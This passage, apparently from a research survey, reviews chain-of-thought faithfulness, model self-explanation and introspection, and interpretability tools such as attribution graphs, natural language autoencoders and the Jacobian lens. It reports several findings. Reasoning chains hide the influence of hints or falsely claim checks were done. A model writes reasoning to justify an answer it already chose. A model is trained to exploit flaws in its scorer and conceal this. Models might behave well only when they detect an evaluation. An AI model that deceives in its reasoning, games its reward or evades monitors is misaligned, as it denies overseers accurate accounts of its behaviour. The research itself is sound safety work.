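direct effect = average of P(q(h), c) − P(q, c)

indirect effect = average of P(q, c(h)) − P(q, c)

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer from adding the hint while keeping the original chain. The indirect effect is the change from swapping in the chain the model wrote with the hint, while leaving out the hint itself. Suppose the probability is 10% with neither the hint nor the altered chain, 30% with the hint alone, and 35% with the altered chain alone. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25.

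With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the altered chains had changed the answer. With the tags, the direct effect was generally larger. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the tags was negative, meaning that the chain made the hinted answer less likely. The published abstract of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* claims only that the absence of hint words does not prove a chain unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful.

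### How far the reply succeeds

That limited conclusion is right, but the evidence from repeated sampling supports less than it seems to. Suppose each chain has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint. The chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

The model can report the hint, since it sometimes does. But 90% of individual chains omit it, and a user normally reads only one. A score of 81% at k = 16 therefore should not reassure that user about the chain they read.

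Zaman and Srivastava respond to the objection that faithful@k merely picks out the favourable samples. They argue that a steady rise does not fit random mentions, and that random mentions would produce similar growth for every type of hint. But a fixed random chance does make the score rise steadily with k, as the calculation above shows. A uniform chance of about 13% would be enough to produce gemma's score of almost 0.9. If the chance for the tags were 0.2%, the score at k = 16 would be only 3%, which would look flat on a graph. Random mentions can therefore produce both the steady rise and the flat curve if their base rates differ.

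The rise also doesn't show that the chains were too short to include the hint. The abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment gave models more attempts rather than longer chains. The researchers avoided longer chains because models may stop early or write unnaturally if forced to continue. Chen and colleagues also found that chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, which counts against this explanation.

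Another weakness of the measurements is that the model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. This makes the exact faithful@k scores doubtful. The conclusions of the ellipsis and forgetting tests are better supported, because they held when the researchers repeated those tests on chains that contained no hint words.

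The indirect effect is the strongest part of the reply, because it shows that a chain can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. However, a chain can also transmit an influence while hiding it. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint could add a slight bias that accumulates as the model reasons, mostly without being mentioned. The professor's remark might lead a model to recall the evidence for C and pass over the evidence for B. Every sentence in the chain could then be true, and the chain could cause the answer, but a reader would not learn that the evidence was selected to fit a suggestion. In Barez and colleagues' terms, such a chain is causally relevant but not complete.

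Written reasoning sometimes also contains false statements, which incompleteness cannot excuse. In Arcuschin and colleagues' question pairs, some chains of thought changed a release date to fit the answer, and the Putnam solution stated that a check had been done but contained no such check.

### When an omission matters

An omitted hint may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right. A proof can be valid even if the model found it because a user suggested the result.

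Omissions matter when the reader uses the reasoning to predict other answers. Suppose a parent writes that a friend who works in a pharmacy thinks tetracycline is fine for a six-year-old. The model agrees and explains that the infection is serious and that the drug works against it. A doctor can confirm both statements without discovering that the model would have advised against the drug if the parent had not mentioned the friend. Omissions also matter in an audit for discrimination, where the omitted influence may be what the auditor is looking for. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore recommend using chains of thought to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones.

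How much an omission matters for monitoring depends on the kind of misconduct. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that faithfulness in every situation is a very high bar, and that most safety analyses may not need it. A monitor may still catch misconduct if the model has to write out its plan.

Taking a suggested answer requires no such planning. Dhoot tested 11 models and found that they followed simple hints without disclosing them at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at only about the baseline rate. He also separates how often a model follows a hint from how often it conceals having done so, since a developer might reduce either. Some chains of thought show this process openly. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer should be A, then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

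Repeated sampling helps an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. If one chain in ten mentions the friend at the pharmacy, a sample of 16 chains will probably include a mention. The investigator can then delete the sentence about the friend from the prompt and ask again, which tests its influence without relying on the model's report. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* builds removal into the system, so that a hint the explanation does not credit cannot affect the answer. The paper proves that this method scores perfectly on the hint test, provided that the model is deterministic and a second model correctly identifies whether the explanation credits the hint.

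## How well models explain themselves afterwards

When a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation comes from a new computation, which may or may not draw on the earlier one. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Many people would give the same account, but the model had used a different method.

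### Two paths to 95

The researchers used what they call an attribution graph to trace the features involved, as they had for the question about Dallas, and found two paths running in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using only the fact that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The feature for this pair works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

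No step in this process carries a 1. The school method adds the ones first because the tens depend on them, but the model works on both at once, and its estimate already includes whatever a carry would add. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they had asked for the explanation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain in different ways. Training on sums favours any weights that produce the right number, while training on explanations favours weights that predict what people write. People who explain such a sum nearly always describe carrying. Training on explanations never compares the description with the features that produced 95, and it would even penalise an accurate description of the two paths, because hardly anyone writes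 one.

The network's design does not rule out a better report. While the model writes its explanation, attention can draw on activations at earlier positions, including those where the model computed the sum. Some of the relevant information is available, but predicting human text does not require the model to report it.

This is one sum in one model, so it cannot show how often self-explanations are wrong. But the evidence for the last-digit path is fairly strong, because the same feature has a similar role elsewhere. It was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year, 1995, can be calculated from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

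### People who misreport their reasons

People also give reasons that played no part in what they did. The classic review is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

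A single shopper could hardly have noticed this effect, which shows up only when someone compares many choices. Nisbett and Wilson therefore also compared people's reports with the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. In several experiments, the outsiders named much the same influences as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour from shared theories about what usually causes such behaviour, instead of observing the cause. They accepted that such reports can be right, particularly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

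Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 fits this pattern, because anyone who had been to school could have written it without observing the model. But the human evidence mostly concerns influences that people had not noticed. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can usually report accurately that they carried the 1, whereas the model misreported the main steps of its calculation.

### Privileged access

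The comparison with outsiders also works for language models. A model has privileged access to its own behaviour if it predicts that behaviour better than another model does after training on the same observations. Without this comparison, a correct self-report is weak evidence of such access. A model that gives its own name correctly may be copying it from the prompt, and one that correctly reports being bad at multiplication may be relying on many earlier corrections of its mistakes.

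Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this comparison with models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked a model to imagine receiving a certain prompt and to predict one property of its response, such as the second character or whether a number it gave would be even. The model had to make this prediction without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and checked the prediction against its response.

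Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour no better than someone who always guesses the most common response. After training on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's average accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model.

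In another experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently without showing it any predictions about its new behaviour. Its predictions still changed to match, which is evidence that it had not simply memorised a description of itself. But the models failed to predict properties of their long outputs, such as stories, and training them to predict their own behaviour did not help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

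Plunkett and colleagues (2025) provide less direct evidence. According to Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, they trained models to report the preferences that governed the models' choices, for example between imaginary flats. Researchers must know the true preferences to check the reports. Accurate reports show that a model can describe a rule it follows, but they establish privileged access only if an outsider with the same evidence does worse.

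*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) objects that an advantage like Llama's may reflect differences between the two models. For example, if Llama tends to continue a list of animals with "zebra" where GPT-4o would write "lion", GPT-4o has to learn that habit from examples, while Llama already has it. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model with very similar models. They asked the models about words and the grammar of sentences, and checked the replies against the probabilities the models assigned to the text itself. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, so the study found no privileged access.

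The two results are compatible if models predict themselves by self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues suggest as a possible mechanism. A model that does this works out internally what it would answer, then reports a property of that answer. It has an advantage in predicting itself over a very different model, but little over a closely related one that would answer the same way. It also doesn't need to know how it produces the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku could correctly predict by self-simulation that its answer to 36 + 59 would end in 5, and still describe carrying when asked about its method.

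### Predicting answers to altered questions

Most users want to know how a model will behave in other cases, and have little use for a list of its features. Counterfactual simulation tests whether an explanation lets a reader predict that behavior. The reader, called the simulator and usually another language model, sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer an altered question. The researcher then asks the model the altered question and compares its answer with the prediction.

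Suppose a model advises against tetracycline for a six-year-old because the drug discolours teeth that are still growing. In this invented example, one reader sees the explanation and another sees only the answer. Both predict whether the model will allow the drug in four other cases:

| Altered question | Prediction with explanation | Prediction from answer alone | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
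| The patient is four | No | No | No |
| The patient is thirty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The patient is twelve | Yes | No | Yes |
| The patient is six, and a friend who works in a pharmacy approves | No | No | Yes |

The first reader gets three cases right and the second gets two, so the explanation adds 25 percentage points. Only this difference counts in its favour, because a reader who knows some medicine can predict much of the model's behaviour without it. The last row also shows an influence that the explanation left out. Hase and Potts use the same subtraction for chains of thought. A chain is actively helpful if the simulator needs it to make the right prediction, and actively harmful if the simulator would have been right without it.

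An explanation can pass this test and still misdescribe the mechanism. In the first three rows, a model that had only MYCIN's rule against tetracycline for children under eight would give the same answers as one that used the fact about teeth. The carrying account does even better, because a simulator that follows it will predict 85 for 47 + 38 and will be right about every sum that the model gets right. Subtracting the baseline removes this score, since the simulator could have done the sum without the explanation, but it does not show that the account is false.

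An intervention could test whether the model adds 36 and 59 by carrying or by combining an estimate of the sum with a last digit. Suppose researchers replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 1 and 2. The last digit should then be 3, with nothing to carry. If the model carries, its answer should fall from 95 to 83. If it combines an estimate with a last digit, the estimate would stay near 92 and the answer should be 93.

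The result also depends on the simulator. A weak simulator may fail to draw the right conclusion from an accurate explanation, and a strong one may predict the answer regardless of the explanation. In part of their study, Hase and Potts address the second problem by keeping only altered questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator has to rely on the model's reasoning to predict its answer.

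### Training on the results of interventions

If ordinary training never compares a model's explanations with its computation, developers can add training that does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on a model and then trained a copy of it, called the explainer, to describe the results. They used three kinds of result as ground truth.

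In the simplest task, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to exam questions, and the explainer had to predict whether the model's answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another, it had to predict the outcome of activation patching, for example whether substituting activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" would change the answer from France to Italy. In the third, it had to describe individual features in words, using only each feature's numbers. Its description had to match a label that an automatic procedure had already given the feature, based on the kind of text that activates it, such as names of cities.

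For the hints and the patching, the model under study was Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often an explainer predicted the entire result correctly:

| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same results | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The low scores without training are consistent with the results of hint tests. Untrained Qwen predicted a changed answer for only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the answer changed for roughly half of them.

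Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the trained explainers as privileged access. The results for features suggest more specifically that an explainer does better when its activations are similar to those of the model it describes, even if it is a different model. When the task was to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored only 64, which rose to 74 once the researchers had aligned its activations with the smaller model's.

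Both explainers only read text in the hint task, so neither has to interpret unfamiliar activations, yet this task still produced the larger gap. Self-simulation could explain that gap. An explainer that answers the question without the hint and reports the result will do well if it answers as the model under study would. Llama doesn't know all the same things as that model, so it will often give different answers.

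An explainer also learns the errors of the method that supplied its ground truth. The automatic feature labels were so noisy that the trained explainer's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels did. Li and colleagues think models' accounts of themselves should supplement direct experiments, and be checked against them when the stakes are high.

### Training the written reasoning

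Hase and Potts apply a similar idea to the chain of thought. They use a hint test, with a cue such as a professor's opinion. A simulator reads the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present and predicts the model's answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

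A model could learn to blame the cue every time, so the score has to penalise false confessions. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

Suppose a cue changes 20 answers out of 100. A simulator that never reports an influence is right 80% of the time, but it detects none of the 20, so its score is zero. If another simulator detects 10 of the 20 and correctly reports no influence on 72 of the other 80, its score is √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67.

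Training improved this score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B on a set of logic questions. Telling the model how the researchers would test it, or letting it reason for longer, helped less. Larger models gained more from training, though they did not start out more faithful. For more varied changes, such as asking about a different substance, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points.

The gain did not extend to cues against an option. All the training cues had favoured an option, so the models had apparently learned to report only that kind of influence. The method also does not aim to remove the influence, so a trained model may defer to the professor as often as before, as long as its reasoning discloses this.

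### Explanations that follow the model's behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so its explanations may describe the model as it was before training. Li and colleagues avoided this by training only a copy and leaving the original unchanged. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the same model learns to explain itself and continues to answer questions.

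Researchers recorded how Qwen3-8B behaved with and without a cue, then trained it to describe how removing the cue would change its answer. A second part of the training kept its ordinary answers close to the original ones, but they still changed somewhat. Suppose the original model answered A with the cue and B without it. The model is then trained to explain that removing the cue changes its answer to B. If the trained model now answers B in both cases, that explanation is out of date, because removing the cue no longer changes its answer.

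The trained model usually explained its new behaviour accurately, even though it had never seen an explanation of that behaviour. The researchers call this introspective coupling. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments about stories from Reddit, and 63% for refusals of requests. The cue in the Reddit task was whether the story was framed as the user's own or someone else's, and the cue in the refusal task was the user's stated role.

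A plausible reason is that the model had learned to reuse the computation behind its answers when writing its explanations. To test this, Guo and colleagues patched activations at many points in the network and measured the effect on both the answers and the explanations. Patches that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the part that stabilised its answers, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

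Coupling does not require perfect training data. In one experiment, the researchers continually rewrote the training explanations so that a chosen share of them matched the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when the share was 70% or more, but not at 60%. In another, they trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour, which matched Qwen's on only 53% of questions. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

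These are better self-reports than the carrying account, because they change when the behaviour changes. But they contain only a prediction, such as "the response would change to B", and no reason for it. Each model was also trained and tested on a single type of cue. Guo and colleagues' account of when coupling arises cannot explain some of their results, and they leave open whether broader training would work as well.

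### Making accounts and behaviour agree

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such agreement a general goal of training. Developers usually score each response separately, which hides many faults. For example, a model that agrees with every user may give a reasonable reply in each conversation, and the fault appears only when someone compares its replies to users with opposite opinions. Pres and colleagues would therefore score groups of responses together. An explanation could simply score 0 if it correctly describes how the model's answer changes between two inputs, and −1 if it does not.

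Training a model this way needs little outside information, which is its main attraction. The model's own behaviour shows whether its account was correct, so nobody has to know the right answer to the exam question. Checking whether two responses are consistent is also usually easier than writing the ideal response. Pres and colleagues add that auditors could use reliable accounts to find problems without searching for each one, and that a model trained this way might report an intention to deceive.

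A score for agreement between a model's claims and its behavior does not determine which of the two should change. Suppose a model claims to ignore its users' opinions but follows them. Training can correct the claim, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or make the model ignore the opinions, which they call self-alignment. They want to use both, and in this case self-alignment may be the better result. But anyone investigating a decision the model made before that training would still have a false explanation of it.

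Changing a model's behaviour to fit its explanation can also make the behaviour worse. Suppose a model weighs a child's age against the severity of an infection, but explains its advice by saying that children should never take tetracycline. The easiest way to make its advice fit that explanation may be to refuse the drug to every child, even one whose infection nothing else will cure. The explanation would then correctly predict every answer. Pres and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a model may become so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour.

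Guo and colleagues tested whether their model's behaviour had become easier to explain by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the new behaviour. The copy matched 78.5% of them, the same rate at which the first model's explanations had matched the old behaviour, so the new behaviour was no easier for an outside model to learn. Hase and Potts included their model's original answers to the questions without cues in the training data, to keep those answers stable.

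Agreement may also hold only in the cases that training covered. Hase and Potts' models did not learn to report cues that counted against an option, and Binder and colleagues' models could not predict their longer outputs. A high score on familiar cues is therefore weak evidence about an influence that nobody thought to include, such as a patient's name in a medical question. Testing new kinds of cue helps, but researchers can only test the kinds they think of.

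Pres and colleagues themselves warn that consistency does not guarantee honesty. They cite experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. They also note that a model trained to describe itself consistently may develop a general representation of itself and its situation. Such a model might recognise evaluations and behave well only during them, even while its accounts of itself matched its behaviour in every test. They therefore want developers who train for consistency to test separately for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

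## Reading the computation from inside the model

A model trained to report what influences its answers may still miss kinds of influence that its training did not cover. Researchers can instead explain its answers using its input, weights and activations, without relying on its reports. This can reveal influences that the model never mentions, but researchers still have to interpret the numbers and can get them wrong.

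Early methods mostly used input attribution, which gives each word of a prompt, or each pixel of an image, a score for how much it affected the output. Many methods calculate this score from how much a tiny change at that point would change the output. For the tetracycline question, the highest scores might fall on the drug's name and "six-year-old". Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some of these methods fail a basic test. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and recomputed the scores. Simple gradients and some other methods passed, but some popular methods still highlighted much the same outlines, so their scores reflected the image more than the model.

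Even if a method passes, it shows only which parts of the input influenced the answer. A high score on "six-year-old" doesn't show whether the model applied an age limit or used the fact that the child's teeth are still growing. To find out, researchers have to trace what the model computes between the input and the answer.

### Attribution graphs

The experiments on the capital of Texas and on 36 + 59 used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model reached one answer to one prompt. Each graph has a node for each active feature and a link wherever one feature strengthened or weakened another.

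Researchers can't draw a readable graph from the model's own units, because a single unit in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion to Lindsey and colleagues' study, Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by substituting a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the MLPs. They train the transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

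The substitute is imperfect. For each prompt, the researchers therefore measure how far its output differs from that of the real MLPs and add the difference back as an error term. They also hold attention fixed, so that every position reads from the same earlier positions as in the original run. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the influence of feature s on feature t becomes a simple product:

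influence of s on t = activation of s × weight of the link from s to t

The total input to a feature is a constant plus the sum of the influences from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and its link to a Texas feature has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the Texas feature's input. If that input totals 1.5, most of it comes from the Dallas feature.

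These corrections limit what the graph can explain. An error term has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the answer may stop there. Because attention is fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to "Dallas" rather than another word. The error terms also force the two outputs to agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that the replacement model works the same way as the original.

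Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even such a graph strictly explains only the replacement model. It becomes evidence about the original model when researchers suppress the Texas features in the original and the answer changes as the graph predicts, because that change would probably not have appeared if the graph had misrepresented the computation. But the suppressed features still come from the transcoder, so the test reduces the researchers' dependence on the replacement model without removing it.

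### Turning activations into sentences

Making and reading the graph for a single prompt takes a lot of work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains a model's activations in English. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is text.

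The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation from one layer and position, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to reproduce the original activation. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

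loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

A system that always predicts the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If predicting the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To get readable text, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read short extracts and list what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the two copies on these lists before the main training, then used a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to that style. In early experiments without this preparation, some runs produced garbled text while their scores rose.

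The preparation alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The descriptions also became more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

One case shows how an NLA can help explain an answer. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then reused its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the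 tool's output.

Researchers can also edit a description and use it to change what the model writes. Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, reconstructed an activation from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that the activation influenced the later rhyme.

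In a larger test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably let them do. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its mentions of the flaws might have come from its own weights rather than the activation. NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention the flaws, though, so the text probably depended at least partly on the activation.

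### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

NLA descriptions often contain false details. One description claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to a particular set of royal annals, but the text did not mention them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were true more often when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they were repeated at several positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

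A description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. Suppose an NLA describes an activation from the tetracycline question as "The patient is a young child, and the model is refusing because the drug harms growing teeth." The reconstructor may recover the activation from the mentions of the child and the refusal alone. The clause about teeth would then not affect the score, so training would not penalise it if it were false. Šekrst and Geld argue that if the clause does change the reconstruction, training rewards it for bringing the result closer to the original activation, not for being true.

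Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested part of this by deleting individual claims. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, so the score partly reflects whether claims are true. But removing a false claim on a related subject also did more damage than removing an unrelated one. Both effects were noisy, and the test covered only claims about the input text, not claims about how the model processed it.

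*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes between matching a description to the right activation and choosing between two nearly identical descriptions of the same activation. Denamganaï tested both tasks using the reconstructor of a publicly released NLA as the reader. The true description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version that differed in a single false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is not clearly better than guessing. Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's own descriptions were true, and any false details in them would make the comparison less reliable.

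Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found similar results in an audit of another released NLA, for Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction when changed. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation certainly contained a topic, the test recovered it only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction stayed accurate after paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to rely on the general subject of the text. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject, which suggests that the verbalizer added many details that the activation did not contain.

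A pair of models trained together could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information the reconstructor can use. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks. A reconstructor trained separately could not use them. The larger NLAs show little sign of this. Shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the Claude NLAs' scores only slightly, and Denamganaï's rewrites also had little effect. Descriptions in ordinary English could still contain a code, but false details are the more immediate problem.

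Changing the training may reduce these false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations compatible with its text rather than a single point. They report that false claims grow under ordinary NLA training on three families of open models, and that their method curbs this growth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such growth in the Claude models, so the problem seems to vary with the model or the training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extend NLAs so that they make fewer false claims and can draw on activations from several layers and positions. They also find that results on every test of an NLA's usefulness improve early in training, but that long training can worsen some auditing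 results. A developer who trains until the reconstruction stops improving may therefore end up with a less useful tool.

### The words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens turns a model's activations into single words instead of sentences, without using a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Geva and colleagues had turned activations into words using the conversion a model applies after its last layer. That works poorly in earlier layers, which represent information differently, so the Jacobian lens first calculates how activations in a given layer affect those in the last layer.

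The researchers take an activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how a tiny change to it would alter the last layer's activations at that position and at every later position t′. They average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

This gives one matrix (a grid of numbers) for each layer. Multiplying an activation by the matrix and then applying the model's usual conversion to words produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, leaving a general tendency to use a word, even if the model does not use it this time.

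Each word in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction among the activations of each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations formed by adding together a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. They can split any activation into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in activations.

To test whether the model could report the words in the readout, researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model named rugby. In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" direction while the model read the question, it usually reported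 lightning but did not use the word elsewhere in its reply.

The model could also bring a concept into the J-space on request. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" and "lemon" appeared in the readout. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. None of this appeared in the text it wrote. When they told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

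To study reasoning, the researchers used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the swap worked because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer 8.

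These results show that the J-space can affect the output, but the rest of the activation might do so equally well. The researchers therefore built representations of concepts without the lens, split each into its two parts and exchanged one part at a time. The table shows how often the new item rose into the model's five most likely replies when it had to name one, and how often the answer to a two-step question changed to match the new concept:

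| Part exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contained most of the variation but had much less effect, and that effect came mostly from restoring the concept to the J-space in later layers, as the last row shows. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe would give.

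### What the model uses without being able to report it

Much of the model's processing does not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as that language's word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

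The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all of these tasks. It determined the answer when the model had to name the language or reason about it, but not when the model only had to continue writing. A word's presence in the readout therefore doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task.

In other cases, the model uses information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the number did appear, and replacing it with another changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement didn't change where the model broke its lines.

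The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position over a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 still classified text and answered multiple-choice questions from the exam set MMLU about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero under the heaviest version of the removal. On mathematics problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This fits the earlier evidence that writing out steps can replace work the network would otherwise have to do internally.

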